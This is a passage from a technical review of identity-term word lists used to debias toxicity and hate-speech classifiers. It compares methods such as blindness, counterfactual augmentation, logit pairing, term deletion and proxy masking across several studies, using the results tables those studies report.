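Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran a more stable experiment on unlisted words, measuring how much a toxicity score changes when one identity term replaces another. Their baseline classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02.

They call a classifier fair in this sense, which they name counterfactual token fairness, if

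|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every copy *x*′ in which one listed identity term has replaced another. Here *f* is the toxicity score and ε is the largest difference that the engineer will accept. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the differences and call the result the gap. The baseline scored the same sentence 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim", so its differences from the version with "gay" are 0.96, 0.70 and 0.52, and the gap for these three swaps is about 0.73. The measure makes sense only when a swap should not change the verdict, so Garg and colleagues concentrated on harmless comments.

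They compared three corrections, all of which need a word list:

- Blindness replaces every listed word with the same marker, so the classifier knows that a text mentions some group but not which one.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged.
- Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the comments alone and penalises the classifier for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently.

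With logit pairing, the quantity that training reduces is

Σ *J* + λ Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|,

where *J* is the ordinary classification loss for a comment, λ sets the strength of the penalty and *g* is the logit, the raw score before the classifier squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, which differ by 7.8. The weakest setting they tried (λ = 0.05) therefore adds 0.39 to the loss for this pair, and the strongest (λ = 5) adds 39.

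Garg and colleagues took the 47 single words from Dixon and colleagues' list of identity terms, randomly chose 35 to use in the corrections and left out the other 12. They trained a convolutional network ten times per method on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, then measured the gaps on short comments from another forum. The table gives the average gaps, and smaller is better.

| Method | Listed words, harmless comments | Unlisted words, harmless comments | Unlisted words, toxic comments |
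|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.071 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.062 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| Logit pairing on harmless comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.068 |

In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, leaving a word off the list mostly left its bias unchanged. The strongest logit pairing cut the gap on harmless comments by 99% for the listed words and by 16% for the unlisted ones. Blindness removed the gap completely for the listed words and did almost nothing for the rest. A correction widened the gap for unlisted words in only one case, from 0.091 to 0.095, and the paper gives no measure of spread to show whether such a small change is real. None of the methods harmed general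 performance, and AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964.

An omitted word can even fare better than a listed one. "Christian" was among the twelve unlisted words, and under blindness the score of "Some people are Christian" rose from 0.04 to 0.16. With the listed words "Muslim" and "straight", the same sentence rose to 0.61, from 0.46 and 0.02 respectively. The shared marker takes on some of the toxicity of all the words it replaces, and it scored 0.54 on its own.

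The network's word vectors may explain why so little of the benefit carried over to words left off the list. Garg and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the listed words' vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average rose from 0.25 without correction to 0.87 with the strongest logit pairing, so the network had learned to treat the 35 words almost as synonyms. But the penalty never compared "Christian" with anything, so it had no direct effect on that word's vector.

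### Spill-over to related words

BERT has already learned from a large body of general text, so it starts training with more information about which words are alike. Cai and colleagues argue that correcting one word in BERT therefore also affects words with similar meanings, an effect known as spill-over. When they corrected the 32 words their detector had found, attributions fell by more than half for words that were only on the manual list, such as "homosexual" and "transgender".

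To check whether similarity of meaning explains the fall, they repeated the correction with a list of six words: "Muslims", "Islam", "Jews", "communist", "racist" and a slur for gay people. They then tracked six unlisted words. "Muslim", "Islamic" and "Jewish" have vectors close to those of several listed words, "homosexuality" and "black" are moderately close to one each, and "race" is close to none. The attributions of the first three rose and fell closely with those of the listed words, and those of the other three did so less closely. The effects of the listed words also seem to add up, since "Islamic" is close to two of them.

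*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) suggests that misleading words gain too much weight because training moves their vectors towards those of words that actually indicate the label. A classifier trained on hateful posts might pull "Muslim" and "Islamic" towards the insults that surround them. If the two words move together, a correction that pulls "Muslim" back could bring "Islamic" with it.

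The evidence for spill-over has weaknesses. Attributions also change during ordinary training, and two that fall over the same period will correlate even if neither affects the other. Cai and colleagues would have needed to track the same words in uncorrected runs to rule this out. "Race" is also a poor test of a distant word because its attribution in BERT was already low and had little room to fall. Finally, a lower attribution does not prove that the classifier flags fewer harmless posts about transgender people.

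Spill-over and shifting reliance can also occur in the same classifier. When Kennedy and colleagues penalised their 25 words, the classifier gave less weight to related words that weren't on the list, such as "mosques", and more weight to "bastard" and "infection".

#### Side effects in newer language models

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, looked for such side effects in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They applied four corrections, each aimed at bias about race, religion, gender or profession, and measured all four kinds of bias after each one. They used StereoSet, which gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype. It also includes an unrelated continuation, which a competent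 model should rate least likely.

Of the checks on kinds of bias that the correction did not target, 31.5% showed a significantly worse result. Only 20.6% of the corrections significantly improved the result for the bias they did target. These figures look like strong evidence that correcting one bias worsens others, but the score behind them mixes two things:

score = *C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) ÷ 50,

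where *C* is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to the unrelated one, and *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype. A model with *C* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers *S* to 55 and damages the model's general competence so that *C* falls to 80, the score is still 72, although the model is less stereotyped. Some of the harm that Chand and colleagues found is therefore probably general damage. Seven of the ten models became less competent on average after correction, and corrections aimed at race lowered the average score for race itself by 1.70 points.

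Some side effects were beneficial. Religion had the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but the test has only 78 examples about religion, so one changed answer moves *S* by 1.3 points. The models were also choosing between sentences rather than moderating comments, so the results are weak evidence of how often a moderation model would wrongly flag an untargeted group.

### An experiment that could reconcile the findings

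The results may conflict because the experiments differ in many ways. Garg and colleagues used a small network and left out words at random, so most omitted words still had related words on the list. Attanasio and colleagues used BERT and removed the only two words for women, and their training was unstable. Cai and colleagues also used BERT but measured attributions rather than errors.

A better experiment would train BERT on one dataset with five different lists:

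1. no list at all;
2. the full list;
3. the full list minus one word;
4. the full list minus every word for that word's group;
5. a list of equally common words that name no group, such as "table".

The fifth list would show how much damage the penalty does regardless of which words it covers. Researchers would repeat the third and fourth lists with many different words. For each omitted word, they would measure its attribution and how often the classifier flags harmless real comments that contain it.

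The pattern across words would then distinguish the explanations. If spill-over is the stronger effect, results for an omitted word should improve more the closer its meaning is to a listed word. If reliance shifts between words, results for an omitted word should get worse the more often it appears in the same texts as listed words. Closeness in meaning and frequent co-occurrence are different properties. "Muslim" and "terrorist" may often appear in the same hateful post without meaning the same thing, while someone who writes "gay" seldom needs to add "homosexual".

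The experiment would need far more than ten runs per version. The shortfall in subgroup AUC in the missing-word test was 2.4 points. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a real difference of that size four times out of five would take about 70 runs of each version. Attanasio and colleagues needed 72 hours on one graphics card for ten runs of the list-based penalty, so 70 would take about three weeks.

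Without a direct test, the evidence suggests that omitting "Muslim" from a list that contains "Muslims" does little harm, at least with BERT. Omitting an entire group is riskier, because the list then has no closely related word whose benefit could carry over to that group.

### A group that early lists barely covered

The lists nearly left out people with disabilities. Kennedy and colleagues listed no words for disability, and Dixon and colleagues listed only "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed". Few studies of bias in text classifiers covered disability either. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, roughly counted 5, compared with 42 on gender and 35 on race.

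Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, measured how mentions of disability change Perspective's toxicity scores. They collected 56 English phrases, such as "a deaf person" and "a person with depression", and used the guidelines of three American organisations to sort them into recommended and non-recommended phrases. They then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each phrase. The toxicity score changed by an average of 0.007 for recommended phrases and 0.057 for non-recommended ones.

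Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues break down the changes by type of disability in a companion paper, *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*.

| Type of disability | Change with recommended phrases | Change with non-recommended phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Chronic illness | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 |
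| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Short stature | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Cognitive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Physical | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Unspecified | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Mobility | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Epilepsy | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 |

A higher score for a non-recommended phrase can be correct, because some of these phrases, such as "a cripple", are insults, though others, such as "a disabled person", are everyday descriptions. The recommended phrases are the better test, and for half of the types they left the average score unchanged or lowered it slightly.

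The bias was much larger in short sentences. "I am a person" scored 0.08, "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. As in "I am a gay man", the other words carry almost no information, so the average over Reddit sentences understates the problem for people introducing themselves. "Mental illness", which Dixon and colleagues had not listed, scored higher than "blind" and "deaf", which they had, but this does not prove that listing those words helped.

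Another explanation lies in the training data. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 405,000 forum comments that human raters had marked for mentions of disability. Of the 4,889 that mention mental illness, 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words unusually common in comments about mental illness included "homeless", "guns" and "drugs". Even if a correction stopped a classifier from relying on "mental illness", these words could still raise the toxicity scores of the same comments.

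The other types of disability, including physical ones, each occurred in fewer than 100 of the comments, so an automatic detector would probably miss "wheelchair". Many of the recommended phrases also contain several words, and no single word in "a person with a mental illness" names a group. A list of single words would have to include "mental" or "illness" to cover that phrase, and the blindness method, as Garg and colleagues applied it, could not handle phrases.

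Commercial moderation services still make large errors on text about disability. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services in 2024. They computed pinned AUC, where 50% is chance, for each group in ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless sentences partly written by a language model. For disability, OpenAI's service scored 93%, Perspective 82%, Amazon's 80%, Microsoft's 68% and Google's 41%. Balancing toxic and harmless texts within each group avoided the known weakness of pinned AUC. Google's service flagged up to 99% of the harmless texts about some groups, with Jewish and disabled people worst affected. Most of the services also often missed hate speech against disabled people. The companies disclose little about how they built these services, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing word contributed to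 the errors.

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to identify abuse aimed at autistic people. The models recognised language related to autism but often missed when it was harmful, because they tended to match keywords, while human annotators also considered the context and the speaker. Adding "autistic" to a word list might reduce such a model's false positives, but it would not help the model detect the abuse it misses.

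## What happens when the list holds too many words

A word list can be too long in different ways. It may include words on which the classifier has little bias to correct. It may include words the classifier needs, because a hostile remark usually counts as hate speech only if it concerns a group. It may also give one group many entries and another none. Cai and colleagues warn against all of these as "over-representation", but each does different damage, and much of that damage depends on how the engineer uses the list.

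### Words that carry little bias

The list by Kennedy and colleagues includes "race" and "brown", which had little influence on BERT's classifications when Cai and colleagues trained it on Gab posts. Explanation regularisation barely penalises such words because it squares the attribution. A word with an attribution of 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the loss at the weak setting. Balancing the training data likewise adds no texts when comments with a word are toxic no more often than average. If 10 of 100 comments with "feminist" are toxic, and so are 10% of all comments, no harmless texts are needed.

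Other corrections do harm. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, the classifier had no bias against "straight" until blindness replaced both "straight" and "gay" with the same marker. The classifier then rated "Some people are straight" as toxic. Their strongest logit pairing also raised that sentence's toxicity score, but only from 0.02 to 0.14.

Most words on a long list may need no correction. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on template sentences built around about 50 terms from the list by Dixon and colleagues. BERT flagged almost every harmless sentence with "gay" or "homosexual", but its average false positive rate over all the terms was only 7.31%. Those two words account for about 4 percentage points of that average, and the other terms average roughly 3.5%.

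#### A score that hides the biased words

Badjatiya and colleagues concluded in 2019 that their classifier was not biased towards the hand-picked terms. They measured how far each word's score on its own exceeded 0.5, counting scores below 0.5 as zero. The average excess was 0.0144 for the 50 hand-picked terms, 0.0666 for the skewed words their program had found and 0.0505 for the words it had found to score high alone.

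An average over 50 words can be small even when a few words are badly biased. If "gay" and "homosexual" each scored 0.86 and the other 48 terms stayed below 0.5, the average excess over 0.5 would be 2 × 0.36 ÷ 50, or 0.0144. With only those two words on the list, it would be 0.36. Adding unbiased words to a list therefore lowers the measured bias even though the classifier has not changed.

The cut-off at 0.5 leaves out how far scores fall below it. Badjatiya and colleagues also published the average distance from 0.5 in either direction, which is 0.1223 for the hand-picked terms. Of this, 0.0144 comes from scores above 0.5 and the remaining 0.1079 from scores below it, so the average score is 0.5 + 0.0144 − 0.1079, or about 0.41.

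| Words | Average excess above 0.5 | Average distance from 0.5 | Implied average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked terms | 0.0144 | 0.1223 | 0.41 |
| Words skewed towards toxic comments | 0.0666 | 0.1473 | 0.49 |
| Words that score high alone | 0.0505 | 0.2101 | 0.39 |

An average of 0.41 is high for harmless words in a collection where about one comment in ten is toxic. Oddly, it is also slightly higher than the average for the words the program picked for their high scores. The most likely reason is that the published figures average ten training runs, so words misused in one run may have been harmless in others.

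Badjatiya and colleagues write that results for different sets of words are generally not comparable, which weakens their claim that the program's words were better than the manual ones. Their examples also weaken it. Before correction, the classifier gave 0.69 to a sentence describing one of John's brothers as homosexual and the other as a black transgender person.

### What deleting the words destroys

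The simplest way to stop a classifier from relying on "Muslim" is to delete the word from every text. To measure the effect of deleting more words, Kennedy and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on Gab posts after removing random subsets of their 25 terms, from none to all, with five subsets of each size. Deleting words reduced false positives on harmless news articles but made the classifier worse at detecting hate. With all 25 words gone, accuracy on the news rose from 75.61% to 89.72%, and F1 on Gab fell from 59.60 to 53.37.

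"I can't stand Muslims" and "I can't stand Mondays" differ only in the last word. If an engineer deletes "Muslims" from the first sentence, the classifier's only input is "I can't stand", which is no evidence of hate speech.

BERT lost evidence in the same way. Its precision and recall imply that it caught about 249 of the 372 hateful test posts before the deletion and about 224 after it. It wrongly flagged about 107 harmless Gab posts both times. The deletion therefore removed more than half of the false positives in the news but none on Gab, and BERT missed about 25 more hateful posts.

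Two later studies allow a check. Purohit and colleagues reran the deletion in 2021. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried a similar method on RoBERTa. They left the words in the texts but set their vectors (the numbers that represent each word in the model) to zero before training.

| Study | Data | Model | Accuracy on harmless news, before and after | F1 for hate, before and after |
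|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Gab | word-counting | 75.61 → 89.72 | 59.60 → 53.37 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Gab | BERT | 77.79 → 89.78 | 67.91 → 63.44 |
| Purohit and colleagues | Gab | BERT | 70.48 → 84.35 | 60.14 → 57.84 |
| Jin and colleagues | Gab | RoBERTa | 72.08 → 83.21 | 49.60 → 43.76 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Stormfront | word-counting | 66.78 → 81.34 | 45.18 → 43.91 |
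| Kennedy and colleagues | Stormfront | BERT | 92.29 → 92.47 | 55.44 → 54.60 |
| Purohit and colleagues | Stormfront | BERT | 91.87 → 93.53 | 56.54 → 55.87 |
| Jin and colleagues | Stormfront | RoBERTa | 73.06 → 70.15 | 53.74 → 49.97 |

F1 fell in all eight rows. Some of the drops, including the one in the rerun on Gab, are small enough to be chance, but the pattern is consistent. On Stormfront, BERT and RoBERTa lost F1 for little or no gain on the news text.

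The experiment with random subsets shows that longer lists hurt performance on average, but not which words are responsible. To find those words, an engineer would need to delete one word at a time and retest the classifier. This would take very little computing with a word-counting classifier, but with BERT, whose F1 on Gab varied by about 3 points from run to run, the effect of a single word would probably be too small to distinguish from that variation.

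A gentler correction for the same 25 words did less harm. The strong penalty on attributions did about as well as deletion on the news, and its recall on Gab was 9 points higher. In the experiments by Kennedy and colleagues, then, most of the damage came from deleting the words rather than from listing them.

### When deletion does not even reduce the bias

Panda and colleagues also tried deleting the identity terms from the Wikipedia training comments by replacing them with BERT's mask, a marker that stands for a hidden word. The average false positive rate on the template sentences rose from 7.31% to 7.69%, and the rates for "gay" and "homosexual" did not fall.

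The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups deleted the words in different places. Kennedy and colleagues removed them from both the training and test texts, so their classifier was never given the word "gay". Panda and colleagues' figures show that the words stayed in their test sentences. Masking them there would have made sentences from the same template identical, giving every term the same false positive rate, but the rates had a standard deviation of about 24 points across terms. An engineer who deletes words during training therefore also has to delete them from every comment the finished classifier processes.

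A classifier can associate a word with toxicity even if its training comments never contained that word. Panda and colleagues suspect that this begins in pre-training, when BERT learns from general text by predicting hidden words from their neighbours. This may tie "gay" to the words around it, which they call proxies. When BERT later learns to associate the proxies with toxicity, it would associate "gay" with toxicity too.

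Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that removing identity terms from the training comments did little to reduce bias in a pre-trained RoBERTa. The removal reduced bias only in a version that started from random weights, which was too inaccurate to use as a moderator because it was right only about 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the pre-trained one.

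#### Deleting the neighbours too

The remedy that Panda and colleagues propose, D-BIAS, makes the list longer. It masks the identity terms and also the words that keep them company, and it finds those words with a measure of association:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [P(*x*, *y*) ÷ (P(*x*) P(*y*))].

P(*x*) is the share of texts that contain the word *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. Dividing PMI by −log P(*x*, *y*) puts it on a scale from −1, for words that never appear together, to 1, for words that always do. Suppose "gay" and "homophobia" each occur in 10 of 1,000 comments and appear together in 5. The PMI is log (0.005 ÷ 0.0001), or 3.9, and the scaled value is 3.9 ÷ 5.3, or 0.74. A word that occurs in 100 comments, one of them with "gay", has a scaled value of 0, because chance alone would produce one shared comment.

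D-BIAS masks every word whose value with at least one identity term reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose by accuracy on held-out comments. They also tested a control that masks 30% of all words at random. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Words masked in training | False positive rate, templates | Spread between terms, templates | False positive rate, real comments | Accuracy, real comments |
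|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31 | 23.89 | 3.55 | 98.43 |
| Identity terms | 7.69 | 24.20 | 3.44 | 98.44 |
| Identity terms and proxies (D-BIAS) | 1.81 | 6.52 | 1.69 | 98.05 |
| Random 30% of words | 7.72 | 23.82 | 4.87 | 98.39 |

The longest targeted list gave by far the best result. On the templates, the false positive rate for "homosexual" fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. The paper gives two figures for "gay", 18% and 38%, and either is a large improvement. The random control did not improve results on the templates, so the benefit came from the choice of words.

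An overlong list may do more harm than the drop in accuracy suggests. A drop of 0.38 points on about 32,000 test comments is about 120 extra errors. If all of them were missed toxic comments, the classifier would have missed an additional 4% or so of the toxic comments in the test. This is a concern because the words on the list most closely associated with "gay" include "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several obscenities or slurs, which are evidence of abuse. Panda and colleagues report accuracy and false positives but not how many toxic comments each version missed.

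### The claim that long lists hurt

Cai and colleagues provide the main evidence that a long list makes a classifier worse. The penalty on the 25 hand-picked words lowered BERT's F1 on Gab posts by 3.7 points. This drop is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

List length is also an unlikely explanation, because the longer, 32-word list from Cai and colleagues' own detector lowered F1 by less than a point. They mainly credit the looser schedule of that correction.

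Their scores at the end of each stage support the same conclusion. BERT's F1 was 48.45 before the penalty began, 47.18 after 1,000 steps with it and 48.02 after another 1,000 without it. So penalizing 32 words lowered F1 only slightly when the penalty was brief and selective. They also stress that their version had the highest accuracy, 89.06%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because so few of the test posts are hateful that a program that flagged nothing would be right 90.4% of the time.

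#### Why the same 25 words helped in one study and hurt in another

Kennedy and colleagues had reported a small gain from the same words at the same strength, and Purohit and colleagues also found one. Two other comparisons found a loss or no change.

| Study | Model | F1 on Gab without the penalty | F1 on Gab with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, weak penalty | BERT | 67.91 | 69.52 |
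| Purohit and colleagues, weak penalty | BERT | 60.14 | 64.24 |
| Cai and colleagues, weak penalty | BERT | 48.59 | 44.88 |
| Jin and colleagues, all the data | RoBERTa | 49.60 | 43.37 |
| Jin and colleagues, half the data | RoBERTa | 37.91 | 38.09 |

Part of the difference arises because 23% of the test posts were hateful in the set that Kennedy and colleagues built, compared with 10% in the one used by Cai and colleagues. When hateful posts are rarer, the same classifier makes more false positives for every hateful post it catches, and F1 falls. Plain BERT in the 2020 study caught 67% of hateful posts and flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, its F1 on the 2022 test set would be about 53, not 68.

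However, the mix of posts does not explain why the penalty helped in one study and hurt in the other, because the same conversion for the weak penalty gives about 54, still a gain of one point. Other differences may matter more. Kennedy and colleagues chose test posts to represent different kinds of target, which probably meant more posts that name a group. They also stopped training when results on held-out posts stopped improving, while Cai and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps. Jin and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier missed hateful posts as often as it flagged harmless ones, which also changes F1.

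The gains in the first two rows are within the range of chance, but the losses in the next two are not. Penalizing 25 words therefore seems to leave F1 unchanged in some set-ups and lower it by four to six points in others. With the penalty, Jin and colleagues saw the false positive equality difference on the template sentences fall from 20.01 to 4.2 on the full data. Every row uses the same 25 words, so these results don't show how a list of 10 or 50 would have affected F1.

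A comparison by Purohit and colleagues on tweets is even harder to interpret. The strong penalty raised F1 from 51.58 to 66.38 and precision from about 49% to 81%. Correcting a few group names could hardly produce gains that large, so something else in the training probably differed between the two versions.

#### A better argument for short lists

Cai and colleagues also argue for short lists because the effect of debiasing can spill over from listed words to neighbouring ones. This was welcome in their results, where it reached neutral words such as "homosexual", but it would not be if the neighbouring word were a slur.

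There is some sign of this in the 2020 results. Kennedy and colleagues ranked the words that pushed BERT towards "hate" before and after applying the penalty. A slur for Jewish people started third and fell 90 places, and its plural fell 190, although neither was on the list. "Jews", which was on the list, fell 773. The two slurs probably kept much of their influence, and some slurs for gay people moved up, so the effect is neither large nor uniform. But a longer list has more neighbours, and some of them will be words that a moderator wants the classifier to respond to.

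### Words with two meanings

Some words on a list refer to identity only some of the time. The 50 hand-picked terms that Badjatiya and colleagues print include "black", "white", "straight", "old", "young" and "blind", but people also write about black coffee, a straight answer and an old car. Automatically generated lists have the same problem. The list from Cai and colleagues includes "left", presumably for its political sense, but the word is also the past tense of "leave".

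The harm again depends on the correction. Swapping listed words to create training examples turns "a straight answer" into "a Muslim answer", which teaches the classifier nothing about how people write. Garg and colleagues leave the problem of such illogical swaps to later work. Using a dictionary to replace words can be worse. At its lowest setting, the program by Badjatiya and colleagues replaced "straight" with "homosexual". Blindness would replace "straight" in "go straight ahead" with the shared marker, which carries some toxicity of its own.

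An attribution penalty works better for listed words that also have an unrelated meaning. If a classifier treats "black" as harmless in "black coffee", the word has a low attribution there and adds almost nothing to the penalty. Klu and Sethi recorded which words in their lexicon have an unrelated meaning, but an engineer still has to decide whether to keep each one.

### When a swap should change the verdict

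Even when a word always names a group, swapping it for another word on the list may rightly change a sentence's score. Garg and colleagues call pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" asymmetric counterfactuals. People use the first as an insult and hardly ever use the second that way, so a classifier that scores them alike has lost information. Stereotypes also produce such pairs, since a remark can be a familiar slander about one group and nonsense about another.

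"Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness" expected that swapping identity words would change whether a comment is toxic mostly when the original comment is toxic. If a comment is toxic because it repeats a stereotype about one group, most swaps make it harmless. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, with exceptions such as "black power", which becomes "white power". The paper therefore tried applying logit pairing only to harmless comments, so that the classifier could still score a toxic comment differently from its swapped version.

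Applying the penalty only to harmless comments still removed most of the score differences on toxic ones. Swapping the identity words in a toxic comment changed its score by an average of 0.241 without correction, 0.029 when the penalty covered only harmless comments, and 0.010 when it covered all comments. The network had learned nearly the same vector for all the listed words, so it could no longer treat them differently in any comment.

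To see what harm this did, the researchers looked at toxic test comments with identity terms. The classifier with the strongest pairing missed 83 that the uncorrected one had caught, and caught 20 that the uncorrected one had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had unequal swaps, and that none of the 20 did. Unequal swaps explain about a third of the newly missed comments. The other 56 outnumber the 20 gains, so the correction also weakened the classifier on comments where the choice of group should not have mattered.

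The losses were larger for some listed words than for others. The table shows the average difference in the classifier's success rate between two identity terms. A lower number means more equal treatment.

| Correction | Difference on harmless comments | Difference on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
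| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong corrections halved the inequality on harmless comments but increased it by more than a third on toxic ones. They reduced false positives for some groups while weakening other groups' protection from abuse. Weak pairing reduced the inequality on both kinds of comment, which suggests that engineers can safely list a word like "gay" if they correct it lightly.

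### Groups with more entries than others

A list can also have too many words for some groups. The table shows how many entries several groups have on three lists. The middle column uses Dixon and colleagues' terms as Badjatiya and colleagues print them.

| Group | Kennedy and colleagues (25) | Dixon and colleagues (50) | Detector of Cai and colleagues (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims and Islam | 5 | 1 | 4 |
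| Jews | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Black people | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hispanic and Latin American people | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Women | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Political groups | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Age | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Disability | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Unequal counts are not always a fault. Kennedy and colleagues took their words from the strongest signals in the Gab data, so five entries for Islam may reflect how often Gab users attack Muslims. Several entries may also be forms of one word, such as "Muslim" and "Muslims", which a list needs to include separately because BERT treats them as different words. Having no entries for a group is more worrying than having five, since that group gets at most some spill-over from the words on the list.

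Still, the number of words listed for each group affects how strongly a correction acts. The penalty adds up over all the listed words in a text. At the weak setting, a post with "Muslims", "Islam" and "Allah", each with an attribution of 0.6, adds 0.108 to the loss, while a post with only "women" at the same attribution adds 0.036. Correcting the post about Muslims can therefore reduce the loss by three times as much. The counts also affect swapping. If a program replaces "gay" with a random choice from the other 49 terms on the middle list, it is eight times as likely to pick an age word as "Muslim". No experiment has kept the length of a list fixed and varied only how the entries divide between groups, so the size of these effects is unknown.

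The imbalance also affects the news test by Kennedy and colleagues, which has about 500 articles for each of the 25 terms. About 2,500 articles therefore contain a term for Islam, 1,000 contain "woman" or "women", and none were chosen for mentioning disability. If a correction raised accuracy by 20 points on the articles chosen for Islam and changed nothing else, the published average would rise by 4 points. The same improvement on the articles chosen for women would raise it by only 1.6 points.

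## Whether a list carries over to other data, languages and years

Writing a good list takes work, so researchers often borrow one. Attanasio and colleagues, for instance, applied the 25 words that Kennedy and colleagues had drawn from Gab posts to tweets about women, tweets attacking many groups and, in translation, Italian texts. A borrowed list can fail if the new texts concern other groups, the new language has different words for people, or the words have changed meaning since the list was written. The experiments on new data and new languages are hard to interpret, and the evidence on the effect of time is only indirect.

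### New data

Kennedy and colleagues tried their list on only one other dataset, sentences from Stormfront, and first cut it from 25 words to the ten that also mattered in that data. The experiment therefore tested a list refitted to the new data rather than the full original. They also limited the news articles to the 5,000 that contain the ten words, so the test could not have shown whether the Stormfront classifier was biased on the 15 dropped words.

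Attanasio and colleagues ran the list unchanged. The table shows how adding the list-based penalty affected BERT on each of their datasets. The second column gives the number of words in the template sentences that were on the list. Scores are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| New data | Template words on the list | Subgroup AUC, without → with the list | Weighted F1 on real texts, without → with the list |
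|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | 2 of 12 | 70.97 → 78.11 | 69.60 → 57.39 |
| English tweets, many targets | 9 of 50 | 69.38 → 56.15 | 64.70 → 76.49 |
| Italian misogyny (list translated) | 2 of 18 | 47.30 → 45.54 | 81.57 → 80.28 |

On the tweets about women, the list improved the ranking of template sentences but worsened performance on real tweets. On the tweets with many targets, it did the opposite.

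The other scores suggest that training broke down in the experiment behind the 13-point drop on the tweets with many targets, which otherwise looks like the clearest failure of a borrowed list. On the template sentences, the version with the list had a weighted F1 of 33.79 and an F1 for hateful sentences of 59.89. A classifier that flags every sentence scores 33.3 and 66.7 on these measures, and one that flags none scores 33.3 and 0. Nine runs that flag everything and one that flags nothing would average 33.3 and 60.0, almost exactly the published figures. On the real tweets, the same mixture would score about 75 and 84, and the published scores are 76.49 and 86.24. The apparent gain on real tweets therefore comes mostly from flagging nearly everything in a collection where 88% of the tweets are hateful.

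The settings may be to blame, because they too were carried over from Gab, where only about 8% of the training posts were hateful. A fair test of the Gab list would have compared it with a list written for these tweets, using the same settings for both.

Other evidence suggests that a correction can carry over from one site to another if the list has the right words. The strongest logit pairing by Garg and colleagues removed nearly all of the score differences between listed words, even on comments from a different site. But they used a general word list that was not fitted to either site. Words that a program extracts from a classifier may carry over less well, since the detectors of Badjatiya and colleagues found almost entirely different words on Wikipedia and on Twitter.

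#### How much of the loss comes from new groups

Classifiers also do worse on new data, with or without a list. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews a study in which BERT's F1 fell by 2 to 30 points when researchers trained it on one of four collections and tested it on another. If most of that loss came from a change in the groups that people discuss, rewriting the list for each new collection would help a lot.

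*On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three older types of classifier. The training tweets concerned only gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, and nearly all made the group the subject of a negative verb. The test tweets came from another collection and had varied sentences about any group. All scores below are F1.

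| Classifier | Same collection | New collection, all groups | New collection, the four groups only | New collection, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.27 | 53.21 | 58.29 | 52.28 |
| Random forest | 70.62 | 51.30 | 52.35 | 50.76 |
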